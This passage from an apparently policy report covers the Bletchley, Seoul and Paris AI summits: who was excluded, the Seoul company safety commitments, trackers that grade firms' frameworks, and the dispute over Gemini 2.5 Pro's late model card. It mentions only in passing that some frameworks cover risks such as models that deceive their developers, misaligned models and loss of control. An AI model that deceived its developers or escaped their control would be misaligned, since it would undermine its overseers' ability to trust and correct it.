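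The letter got a lot of coverage. *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), the campaign's own log for the week to 6 November, lists 39 online and print items, two news agencies and eight broadcast entries, including the BBC's evening television news. The Financial Times had the story first. The total slightly overstates the coverage because several entries are the same agency story on different sites. Three, for example, are one article about cutting-edge AI and fears for humanity. Even so, reports of the summit across much of the world's press included the complaint that workers were missing from it. The letter's website had about 4,600 visitors, so most people heard the argument through journalists.

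On 31 October the government published the guest list and a summary of its engagement before the summit. It did not mention the letter in either. The government had already said it would publish a summary, so the timing is weak evidence that the letter prompted it. The summary is still the fullest account of the government's side.

In that summary the UK government acknowledged that attendance at the summit was limited and described 24 events held beforehand, most with a minister present. The government had six partners: two national academies (the Royal Society and the British Academy), the Alan Turing Institute, the trade body techUK, the entrepreneurs' network Founders Forum and the British Standards Institution. Officials said they had engaged with hundreds of individuals, businesses and organisations. They reported that participants broadly agreed with the summit's choice of risks but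 also raised bias, deepfakes, financial crime, autonomous weapons and the effect on jobs.

As a reply to the signatories, this has obvious gaps. None of the six partners is a union or a rights group, and the summary has nothing about unions. The British Academy's *Joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* page describes the Academy's event, one of the four original official ones, as a private roundtable. Officials did not attribute views to participants or say which views they had accepted. They wrote that the discussions had helped to shape the conversation on AI safety, but the five objectives had been public for more than a month before the first official event, on 11 October.

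Sunak had defended the choice of subject in a speech on 26 October, saying that people did not need to lose sleep over existential risk right now, but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if it materialised. That is a legitimate argument for holding a summit on the subject, but it has no bearing on who should attend.

### Were the complaints fair?

The complaint that people had been left out was right about workers. Neither the International Trade Union Confederation, which represents more people than live in most of the countries at the summit, nor any of its members had a place there. None of the letter's three coordinators was on the list either.

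For civil society as a whole, the complaint is accurate only in its milder form, "selective and limited". Abby Burke of Open Rights Group went too far in saying that the government had excluded critical expert and activist voices, because the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute were both invited. AI Now, a New York research institute that studies the power of the large technology companies, signed the letter and attended the summit, as did Mozilla. Cantwell-Corn names both among the signatories in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*.

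Amba Kak, AI Now's executive director, attended both days at Bletchley, including the smaller second day, which Byline Times had expected to take place without civil society. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023), she told ministers and executives that she was one of "woefully few civil society voices in the room". She argued that AI was entrenching a handful of companies that already controlled the data, chips and cloud computing, and hoped the room would be very different in Korea and France. The UK Government, as chair, called the same talks "a broad and inclusive discussion" in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

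Kak's presence and the invitation to the Algorithmic Justice League count against the idea that the government was trying to avoid critics. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation that signed the letter, suggested this motive, pointing to the government's expansion of police facial recognition. The invitations fit better with a preference for expertise over representation. The five rights groups on the list do research or advocacy on technology, and none speaks for a mass membership. Similarly, on the frontier-safety side, researchers and funders got places and the street protesters of PauseAI did not. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning body as well as a research funder, is the main exception. Politics may also have played a part, since Sunak's Conservative government had spent much of 2023 in disputes with public-sector unions.

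The guest list is poor evidence of how much weight the summit gave to distant risks, because its split of seven frontier-safety groups to five rights groups is nearly even. The programme is better evidence, and the government more or less agreed with its critics about what it covered. Officials said they had put misuse and loss of control first and left the rest to other processes. "Remote" is a fair word for some of these risks, but misuse included attacks on computer systems, which are hardly speculative. Amnesty International put the objection more precisely when its head of algorithmic accountability noted that Sunak had just promoted AI for catching benefit fraud without acknowledging how such systems discriminate. This weakened the government's defence, because the domestic process meant to handle present harms was the responsibility of a prime minister who seemed not to have noticed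 some of them.

### Seoul had a wider agenda and fewer seats

The South Korean and British governments, which co-hosted the second summit in May 2024, partly addressed the complaint about subject matter. According to the programme in the UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ministers spent one session on safety and another on wider damage, including energy use, the labour market, disinformation and bias. Officials had kept most of the second session's topics out of Bletchley. In the declaration, governments also promised to include a wide range of stakeholders "actively" in discussions of AI, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* reported that promise alongside the complaints from 2023.

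Civil society had less access to the Seoul summit than to Bletchley. Leaders met by video on the first day with a limited number of participants, and civil society could join only the ministers' session on the second. The participant list in the UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) has nine entries under academia and civil society and 18 under industry.

| Type | Bletchley | Seoul |
|---|---|---|
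| Universities, research institutes and public bodies | 27 | 4 |
| Frontier-safety groups | 7 | 2 |
| Rights and labour groups | 5 | 1 |
| Other | 7 | 2 |
| Industry | 40 | 18 |

The two frontier-safety groups were the Future of Life Institute and Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing. Ada Lovelace was the only rights group left. Kak had hoped for a different room, but her organisation, AI Now, was no longer on the list. Industry had slightly fewer entries than academia and civil society at Bletchley, but twice as many at Seoul. These counts depend a little on how organisations are classified, since the UK government listed Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute under academia in 2023 and under industry in 2024.

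Most of the shrinkage probably happened because Seoul was a smaller, partly virtual meeting between two larger ones. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* says that the summit followed the same invitation list as Bletchley, which may be roughly true of governments but cannot be true of everyone else. The organisers still had to choose whom to cut, and they cut civil society more than companies.

Korean groups protested the day before the opening. In Minbyun's *인공지능의위험성으로부터시민의안전과인권을보호하기위한 견고한국제규범을마련할것을한국정부와각국정부에촉구한다* (2024), a joint statement in Korean and English, six organisations welcomed the summit in principle but objected to how the government was running it. Minbyun is an association of progressive lawyers, and the others included the digital-rights network Jinbonet and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. They said that groups critical of the government's AI policy had not been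 invited, and that the summit's website did not properly explain who the invited stakeholders were. Inclusion was one of the summit's themes, and the groups argued that this should mean treating poorer countries and marginalised people as participants in governing AI. They wanted an open forum instead of an "elite club" of a few rich states.

The list supports what they said about Korean civil society, since its Korean entries are two universities and four companies (LG, Naver, Samsung and SK Telecom). With nine civil-society places for the whole world, any host would have disappointed most of its own charities. But the groups left out were also fighting the science ministry over a bill to regulate AI, which had no penalties because the ministry feared holding back industry. They had reason to suspect that this dispute was why they weren't invited.

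### Paris and the demand for rules

The Paris summit was much larger than Bletchley or Seoul. The French organisers set up a steering committee and working groups that included people from outside government, which gave some civil society organisations a formal role in the preparations for the first time in the series. Hickok and colleagues judge that these bodies had a variable effect and note that entry to the main summit was still restricted. They advocate wider participation, so it is fair to make some allowance for that, but they criticise the more open summit in New Delhi in much the same terms.

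They call the result a "participation paradox", in which hosts increasingly invite civil society to speak on panels but still leave it out when they set the agenda and make decisions. At Bletchley, a rights group was either in the building with the ministers or not, whereas in Paris a group could sit on a working group and speak at a side event without getting near the people signing the Statement.

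Five days before the summit, the French think tank Renaissance Numérique published an appeal with more than 40 signatories. The organisers had said they wanted the meeting to be as inclusive as possible, but Renaissance Numérique complained in *Global AI governance* (2025) that nobody knew which civil society groups would take part or on what terms. The signatories made three requests for the summit and, above all, for the period after it.

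- **Open selection.** Public authorities should explain how they choose civil society members for expert groups, for example in standard-setting or at the European Commission, and publish the process. They should also look beyond the best-established organisations.
- **A duty to respond.** Summit participants should encourage clear mechanisms for feedback, so that contributors can learn what became of their proposals.
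- **Funding.** Many groups have very little money, and dedicated funds would let them contribute over a long period.

The Bletchley signatories had asked for seats, but these signatories asked for rules about how organisations get seats and what happens once they are there, which is harder for a host to satisfy with a few late invitations. People who agree about little else signed the request, including Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data, one of the three groups behind the 2023 letter, and Maxime Fournes, co-founder of PauseIA, the French counterpart of PauseAI. Campaigners against algorithmic dismissal and campaigners against superintelligence want different things from a summit, but a host can ignore either group without giving a reason.

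Publishing selection criteria would be the easiest of the three requests for a host to meet, though it would probably lead to arguments with the groups it turned down. A duty to respond would take more work but is quite common in domestic politics. The UK government document that summarised the Bletchley engagement did not respond to any of it, yet it promised a formal response to the consultation on the AI white paper. For an exercise as large as the French consultation, officials could answer by theme instead of writing to all 11,000 participants.

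Funding is the most awkward, because a group that depends on a host's money may be slower to criticise the host. Some groups also need it more than others. The Future of Life Institute could pay a full-time lead for Paris from its own budget, but Connected by Data could not easily do the same for every summit. Foundation money would avoid the dependence on governments, although foundations have their own preferences about which causes to support.

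The appeal came too late to affect the Paris guest list, and there is little sign that it changed the next summit's procedures. Thirteen months later, Hickok and colleagues were still asking for a standard way to receive contributions and connect them with outcomes. By then India had widened access a good deal, with accredited events and public entry, but wider access does not ensure that participants' contributions get a response.

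### A small room or a large one

Hosts have a reasonable case for keeping the central meeting small. If 100 people share an eight-hour day equally, each gets under five minutes, and with 1,000 people each gets about half a minute. Ministers are also more willing to admit uncertainty or change position in private. Bletchley's most concrete promise, that companies would let governments test new models before release, came on the restricted second day.

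It is less clear that the summit's small size produced the promise on testing. Diplomats had settled most of the Bletchley Declaration before the summit, and officials had probably done much the same with the testing plan. If the bargaining happens in the weeks beforehand, the size of the summit matters less than who can see the drafts. An excluded union loses a chance to speak to ministers, which has some value, but it may not lose any influence over the text, because the charities that attended had little influence either.

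Large meetings also let ministers hear from people who have dealt with AI systems as workers or claimants, and they give journalists more critics to talk to. But participants rarely negotiate at them. Hickok and colleagues suggest learning from internet governance meetings, including the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations gathering of governments, companies and civil society. The forum is open to almost anyone, and it does not draft agreements for governments to sign. A host that copied it would get wide participation but would need to hold negotiations elsewhere.

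As a compromise, hosts could keep the summits small but change who attends. Bletchley could have given trade unions three places by leaving out three of the companies that did not build powerful models, without affecting the time for discussion. Civil society could also choose some of its own delegates, so that the host no longer decides which critics it hears. The frontier-safety groups and the rights groups would then have to agree on how many places each should have, a dispute they have so far been able to leave to the host.

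Any such change has to come early. The British letter appeared two days before the summit, the Korean statement one day before and the French appeal five days before, all too late to change the guest list. The campaigners were late partly because hosts had kept their lists private or vague, so groups could not be sure they were excluded until there was almost no time left to object. A group can ask a host for its selection criteria without knowing who is on the list, and can do so as soon as the government announces a summit.

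## Winning promises from AI companies and checking them

The promises AI companies made at the Seoul summit are more detailed than anything governments have signed at these summits. They build on a small non-profit's 2023 proposal that developers should decide in advance which test results would make them stop. After Seoul, other non-profits began checking what the companies did.

### The text of the Seoul commitments

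Each of the sixteen companies promised to develop its frontier models responsibly and to demonstrate this by publishing a safety framework on severe risks before the Paris summit. They also affirmed a list of existing good practices, including red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its flaws, and protecting unreleased model weights, the trained numbers that make a model work. The text then sets out eight numbered clauses, which the table paraphrases from AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the full text.

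| Clause | What the company promises | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks before deploying a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training; consider outside evaluations as appropriate | Which outside evaluations count |
| II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards; explain the choice and give examples | What "severe" and "intolerable" mean |
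| III | Explain how it will find and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds | How well the safeguards must work |
| IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold; continue only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below; in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all | Who checks the company's assessment |
| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this | How much |
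| VI | Keep to clauses I–V and assign roles and resources for doing so | Who audits it |
| VII | Be open with the public about implementation, unless that would increase risk or disproportionately reveal commercial secrets; share more with trusted bodies such as its home government | When it must publish |
| VIII | Explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society and others take part in assessing its risks and its framework | Whether they take part |

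Clause IV matters most because it commits a company to give up a model it cannot make safe enough. But the company sets the standard, runs the tests and decides whether the model passes. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the clauses, each time weakening a duty to test early or to involve others.

Two other passages may weaken the text more. The preamble allows a company's approach to any of the eight clauses to "evolve" if the company publicly explains why. The definitions limit the commitments to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company that has fallen behind can therefore argue that it no longer builds frontier AI and has no obligations, which may explain why some smaller signatories have been silent.

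The text does not make anyone responsible for receiving the frameworks, judging them or penalising a company that publishes none. Governments did commit to work on proposals for thresholds before Paris, according to the UK government's closing announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. For the time being, each company would choose its own thresholds.

There was already reason to doubt that voluntary promises would be enough. Four major developers had agreed around Bletchley to let the UK's safety institute test models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three had not yet done so. When Computer Weekly asked whether the voluntary approach was enough, the UK Government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Yoshua Bengio thought the promises needed to be backed by regulation.

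### From METR's proposal to sixteen signatures

METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, began as the Alignment Research Center's ARC Evals project. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea of these company policies to METR's own work in 2023. Under such a policy, a developer would list the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to handle with its current protections, test for them as its models grew, and stop if a model acquired one before better protections were ready. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy.

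The British government then took up the idea. Before Bletchley, it asked the leading developers for their safety policies and published a paper of good practices that included "responsible capability scaling". Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge compared the replies with 42 practices in the paper. No company scored above 82%. Google DeepMind scored 75%, with most of the lost points due to a scaling policy it was still preparing, and Meta scored 48%. At the Seoul summit, more than twice as many companies promised to provide their safety policies by a set date.

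METR therefore deserves a good deal of credit for the content of the Commitments, but it is harder to credit METR, or any campaign, with the signatures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit opened, so they gave up little by signing. The companies also had an interest in a voluntary text that let them write their own rules while the European Union was preparing binding ones.

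The summit's effect is easier to see among companies that had no framework. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published one in February 2025, most within a week of the opening in Paris. A public list of signatories and a fixed date probably explain that timing. Some of these companies might have written one anyway for the EU, whose duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but those duties don't easily explain why all six published in the same fortnight.

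The result also fell short of what many campaigners wanted. FLI's 2023 open letter called for an immediate pause, but a scaling policy lets a company continue until its own tests give it a reason to stop. Rights and labour groups got very little. The promises closest to their concerns are research on societal risks and tools that help users recognise AI-generated sound and images.

### Who published a framework

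METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, had eleven frameworks in March 2025, a month after the Paris summit. One belonged to Magic, an American start-up that signed after the Seoul summit, and xAI's was only a draft. So at most ten of the original sixteen companies met the deadline, or nine if a draft does not count.

At the end of 2024, only four of the sixteen original signatories had a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Naver. A figure of twelve out of sixteen by December 2024 also circulates, but it cannot be right. It probably comes from later counts of all published frameworks, which include those of Magic and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Both signed late, as did the Chinese companies 01.AI and Minimax. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page shows that officials added names on 7 February 2025, three days before Paris.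 NVIDIA published its framework after METR's March list, bringing the total to twelve out of twenty signatories.

The count for the original sixteen has stayed at ten. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a SaferAI study revised in March 2026, lists the same ten, with xAI's final version in place of its draft. Future of Life Institute staff checked seven of the sixteen for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, and found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had nothing. The table combines these counts with the two sets of marks explained in the next part.

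| Original signatory | Framework by March 2025 | SaferAI score | FLI grade for framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | Yes | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | Yes | 21% | C- |
| Google | Yes | 20% | C |
| Amazon | Yes | 18% | Not graded |
| Microsoft | Yes | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Draft; final in August 2025 | 16% | D |
| Naver | Yes | 10% | Not graded |
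| Cohere | Yes | 8% | Not graded |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No | None | D- |
| Mistral AI | No | None | F |
| IBM | No; a summary of its existing governance | None | Not graded |
| Samsung | No; a framework for AI on its devices only | None | Not graded |
| Inflection AI | No | None | Not graded |
| Technology Innovation Institute | No | None | Not graded |

### How the trackers work

When the Commitments came out, a forum post, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, called them close to the best anyone could have hoped for. But it complained that people paid almost no attention to what company policies contained or whether companies followed them. By the Paris summit, four organisations were doing some form of this checking.

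The tracker based most closely on the Seoul commitments comes from the Midas Project, an American AI watchdog. The Midas Project (2025) released its Seoul Commitment Tracker on 19 February 2025, nine days after the Paris summit opened, and compared each company's policy with the parts of the promise. It found that most signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had left at least part of the promise unmet. It also found that many policies did address the dangers that safety experts had warned about, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

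METR compares frameworks without grading them. It describes the elements they share, such as thresholds, security for model weights, conditions for halting and accountability arrangements, and states that listing a document is not an endorsement. METR also offers to help companies write their policies, so ranking them would be awkward.

SaferAI grades the text of the frameworks. Its first ratings, released in October 2024, were marks out of five based on everything a company had published. SaferAI explained in *Towards quantitative AI risk management* that no company came close to "strong", which meant more than four. Chow (2024), in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*, reported that xAI came last. The next round, in July 2025, covered only the frameworks and used percentages, so scores from the two rounds are not comparable.

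The current method has 65 criteria in four equally weighted parts, which cover how a company identifies risks, how it sets the amount of risk it will accept, which safeguards it promises, and who inside the company decides and checks. Stelling and colleagues took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% on one it covers in an exemplary way. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher scores the first three parts and another the fourth, then two more check for consistency. SaferAI publishes the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores.

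The median score among the twelve companies is 18%, and the scores of the best-known companies hardly changed between July 2025 and the latest edition of the study. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Almost none had a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody had listed yet, and seven scored zero on internal audit. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on each criterion would score 51%. That is the study's most useful number for campaigners, because a company cannot easily call a measure impractical when a competitor has already promised it.

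SaferAI's percentages do not show whether a company kept its Seoul promise. The researchers describe their standard as aspirational. They chose it to find the gaps between what AI companies do now and what would be standard in other high-risk industries, which have had decades to develop their practices. Cohere scored 8% but published a framework on time, which Mistral has never done.

The 2026 edition of FLI's AI Safety Index has 37 indicators in six areas, which cover risk testing, current harms and whistleblower protection as well as frameworks. FLI's staff collect the evidence, and seven outside experts, among them Stuart Russell and David Krueger, grade each company in each area they review. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and FLI averages the grades. In July 2026 Anthropic came top with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C and Meta with a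 D+. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Four companies had lower grades than in the previous edition, in December 2025, and only Meta had a higher one, though FLI had since added two indicators and a panel member.

Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index's method did not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and change, and an index that rewards control over a live service may well suit its competitors better. But Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek also release open models, and all three ranked above Mistral. The objection doesn't bear on Mistral's missing framework, because the company promised one at Seoul whatever kind of models it made.

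FLI's own campaigns also affect the marks it gives. Companies earn credit on one indicator for answering FLI's questionnaire, and on another for endorsing the October 2025 statement it organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence. A careful company could reasonably refuse to sign that statement. SaferAI also has an interest in its ratings, since it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. SaferAI discloses this, and readers can check the score against its published reasoning.

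Agreement between the two ratings is weaker confirmation than it seems, because FLI uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence when it grades frameworks. Where the ratings differ, the cause is usually method. SaferAI ranks Meta just above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework gives more detail on how a catastrophe might happen, while FLI's experts rank Google higher.

### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

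The best-known accusation that a company had broken its Seoul promise concerned Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model to the public on 25 March 2025, labelled "experimental", without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's limits and safety tests. Google published a short card about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April.

PauseAI made this its test case. It protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June and organised an open letter accusing the company of violating the Commitments. By the end of August, 60 British parliamentarians had signed the letter. The signatories asked Google DeepMind to treat a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it, to give a timetable for safety reports, and to say which outside bodies test each model and when.

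Google DeepMind told journalists that it was fulfilling its commitments, including those from Seoul, and that the model had gone through rigorous checks, some of them by the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). The company said it gave the institute access only after the March release.

Both sides can find support in the wording of the Commitments. Clause I requires a company to assess risks before deploying a model, and Google could say that it had done so internally, since companies need to consider outside results only "as appropriate". Clause VII requires openness with the public, and the companies also affirmed that they would publicly report what their models can and cannot do, but neither promise has a deadline. The "experimental" label is a weaker defence, because the text has no exemption for experimental releases and people were already using the model.

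A safety report published three weeks after a release comes too late to inform the decision to release, so the parliamentarians were right about the purpose of the promise, even if Google may not have broken its literal wording. They asked for a definition of deployment, a deadline and named testers. The Seoul text has none of these, so their demands amount to amendments. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute, and Google did not admit a breach.

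SaferAI's ratings don't cover model cards, so publishing one late doesn't affect a company's score. In their discussion of limits, Stelling and colleagues give the similar example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

### Promises that changed after Seoul

Companies have rewritten their frameworks several times since 2024. Anthropic's had reached version 2.2 by May 2025, and METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.0 in February 2026 and four revisions since. In version 3.0 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

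Anthropic argues that a careful developer that stops alone leaves the field to less careful ones. That is a serious point, and Anthropic could reasonably have made it in 2023. But sixteen companies signed together at Seoul partly so that none would have to stop alone. If each company makes its restraint depend on the others, none has a reason to go first. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) complained of a "moving goalpost", and FLI found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own. FLI recommends that Anthropic reverse the change to its pledge, but still gives the company's framework the highest grade, partly because Anthropic now promises third-party audits.

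Several frameworks now judge a model by comparing it with what competitors have already released. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* distinguishes absolute risk, the total danger, from marginal risk, the danger a model adds to some baseline. Marginal risk is easier to measure, and it makes sense for a company to ask whether its model adds anything to what criminals can already get. But the baseline rises with every release. Five companies could each correctly judge that their own model adds only a little risk, and together reach a level that all of them had once called intolerable. Clause IV of the Commitments makes no allowance for what competitors do.

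xAI went further than most in removing detail. Its draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August left out. In between, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft, according to an assessment that Stelling and colleagues cite.

Some changes have made frameworks stronger. Google DeepMind now covers manipulation, misaligned models and the internal use of models, and Meta has added provisions on loss of control. A company can change its framework without breaching the Commitments if it explains why. Anthropic did better than some of its competitors on this point, because it announced and defended its change. Stelling and colleagues found other revisions with no clear justification. Without a record of changes, outsiders can hardly tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

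### What a rating can show

Trackers are most reliable on whether a document exists and how firmly it commits the company. Anyone can open Mistral's website and look for a framework, or check whether Google wrote "may" or "will". Trackers can also show change over time if the method stays the same, which is why SaferAI now keeps its criteria fixed.

They are much weaker on what happens inside a company. SaferAI takes each framework at face value, so it may underrate a company that does more than it publishes and overrate one that makes good promises and ignores them. It also scores whether a process exists, not whether it works, so a company can get good marks for a threshold set too high to catch anything. FLI sends companies a questionnaire to fill some of these gaps, but it cannot verify the answers. For example, its 2026 entry for Anthropic under the Seoul commitments relies on Anthropic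 itself as the source for describing the framework as "substantially implemented".

It is also unclear how much the ratings influence companies. SaferAI hopes that companies will care about their reputation with regulators and future employees. Meta rose in the Future of Life Institute (FLI) table after publishing a fuller framework, but it and its competitors were also preparing for new laws in Europe and the United States. The low, flat scores in SaferAI's ratings suggest that embarrassment alone achieves little. FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had already cited the widening gap between companies as evidence that voluntary pledges were inadequate.

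Legislators have begun to add the enforcement that the Seoul text lacked. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign its safety chapter to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it. Regulators can use the trackers' work to see where a framework lacks detail or is out of date. But because California can fine companies for breaking their own frameworks, a company that sets precise thresholds takes on more legal risk than one that writes "may consider". The law could therefore encourage the vague wording that SaferAI marks down.

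## Opposing the turn from safety to investment in Paris

The safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul were due by the Paris summit. The French government could have asked the companies to present them there and answer ministers' questions, but it organised the summit around investment and the use of AI. French frontier-safety groups could not change the programme, and each objected to it in its own way.

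### Five themes, with safety inside one

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, whereas Britain had called its own the AI Safety Summit. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action* reported that before the French summit opened, some people in the safety community worried that the new name meant an agenda built around growth. The programme had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI (which included safety), and global governance.

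On paper this left a fair amount of room for safety concerns. In a memo on the summit, the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs wrote that building trust meant anticipating the most extreme risks as well as dealing with already visible harms, such as deepfakes and the theft of personal data. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, used the trust theme to present several months of work with French and foreign partners, according to its *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). Attacks on computer systems had also been on the Bletchley agenda, so part of the frontier-safety programme survived in Paris, handled by officials who treated it as ordinary security work.

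*'Devoid of any meaning'* (Davies, 2025), a report for Euronews, described the main hall as closer to a tech fair or a festival, with lavish corporate side events and a DJ to close the first day at the Grand Palais. Bouverot, Macron's special envoy, dismissed existential risk as "science fiction", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that delegates heard this message from the opening address onwards. Banners in the hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

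Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who gave the opening keynote, uses that slogan sensibly, to argue that governments should learn the facts about a technology before they make policy on it. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), she also called for guardrails. But the International AI Safety Report, which about 100 scientists had worked on, was the closest thing to a scientific consensus that anyone had brought to Paris. If the organisers had followed the slogan on their banners, they would have put the report on the main stage instead of giving it a side event in a back room.

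The *AI Action Summit report*, a summary hosted by the United Nations platform AI for Good, called Bengio's assessment "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that "looked to tools not rules". It also repeated a joke by a former Chinese ambassador to Britain, who had suggested filing the assessment under "too long, didn't read".

The programme had no session on the Seoul promises either. CSIS found that none of the companies presented its safety framework at the event, and that they used the stage to show new products. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that participating organisations hastily arranged presentations on frameworks and security threats in hotels around the city. A session would have let governments compare the frameworks that companies had just published and ask about the missing ones. Mistral, the French company that the hosts were promoting most eagerly, had not published one. This gave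 the organisers a reason not to want the comparison, though there is no evidence that it influenced them.

### The investment announcements

At the end of the first day, Macron told investors and company heads that they should choose France and Europe for AI, and that "this is exactly what this summit is about" (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). He said France had 35 sites ready for data centres and plenty of nuclear electricity to run them, having exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before. He joked that a friend across the ocean said "drill, baby, drill", while in France one only had to "plug, baby, plug". He also promised to simplify rules and speed up permits, using the rebuilding of Notre-Dame cathedral as the model.

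Press figures for the investment vary, so the table takes its figures from Macron's speech and from a March parliamentary hearing with Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025).

| Announcement | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment in France | €109 billion | Private investors, French and foreign |
| European Union investment plan | €200 billion | €50 billion public, the rest private |
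| Giant computing centres for training large models, within the EU plan | €20 billion | Public |
| Current AI, the public-interest foundation | €400 million at the start | Governments and companies |

Most of the differences between published figures have simple causes. Some commentators give the French sum in dollars, as $112 billion. Others put the EU's public share at €58 billion because they add an existing programme of smaller "AI factories" to the new plan.

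The French total of €109 billion is a sum of private pledges, which Macron said were "confirmed" in Paris. Some of the projects had probably been under discussion for a long time, and the summit gave their backers a date and an audience for announcing them. Macron compared the figure with recent American announcements and said it was on the right scale for a smaller country. The obvious comparison is Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to spend about $500 billion over four years. By population he was about right, since the United States has roughly five times as many people as France. But he gave no end date for the French investment beyond "the years to come".

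Campaigners cared more about the proportions than the totals. The fund meant to serve the public interest began with less than half a percent of the sum pledged to French infrastructure. Europe was also putting public money into training very large models, the kind of system that frontier-safety groups most wanted governments to watch. In his speech, Macron discussed copyright and children, left "smart regulation" to the next day's talks with heads of state, and did not mention extreme risk.

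### SaferAI's argument for going around the summit

Before the Paris summit, SaferAI had been rating how well companies managed risk, work that the summit programme left out. Its fullest public response came after the summit in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary by its founder, Siméon Campos, and Chloé Touzet, who worked on its policy. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published the commentary.

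Campos and Touzet accepted that Macron had got what he wanted, calling the summit a successful fundraiser but a setback for managing AI risk. They thought the timing made the setback worse, because the race for investment was speeding up just as developers themselves were warning of misuse and accidents, and research gave little reason to think anyone could reliably control the systems. They feared an "AI safety winter", in which governments and researchers would stop working on the problem because it had gone out of fashion.

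Campos and Touzet then looked for places where safety work could continue. Researchers at the side events had shown a year of real progress on managing AI risk. The first drafts of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models contained promising rules on risk management, and the president of the European Commission had proposed a research council for AI modelled on CERN. Britain had refused to sign the Paris Statement and was still funding its own safety institute. Their main proposal built on these developments and called for a British and European "AI risk management bloc" whose members would present themselves as "safe AI champions".

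The French government wanted national champions and a European alternative to America and China, and Campos and Touzet presented safety as a way to get both. This was shrewd, because an official who dismissed concerns about losing control of AI might still listen to an argument about competitive advantage.

Their argument is weakest on the British refusal, which they took as a sign that London was willing to defend what it had begun at Bletchley. Laetitia Saint-Paul, who chaired the hearing with Chappaz, thought Britain wanted to keep room for its own industry to grow. Days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute went on testing models, so the bloc remained possible, but Britain was also narrowing the subject.

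Campos and Touzet preferred to split the summit series into two tracks, but they looked to nuclear history for a fallback in case governments could not repair the summits. At a conference in Geneva in 1955, governments sent technical experts to share knowledge about civilian nuclear power. The conference brought Cold War rivals together to discuss the technology's benefits, but according to Campos and Touzet it also drew attention to nuclear safety and led to a permanent international forum.

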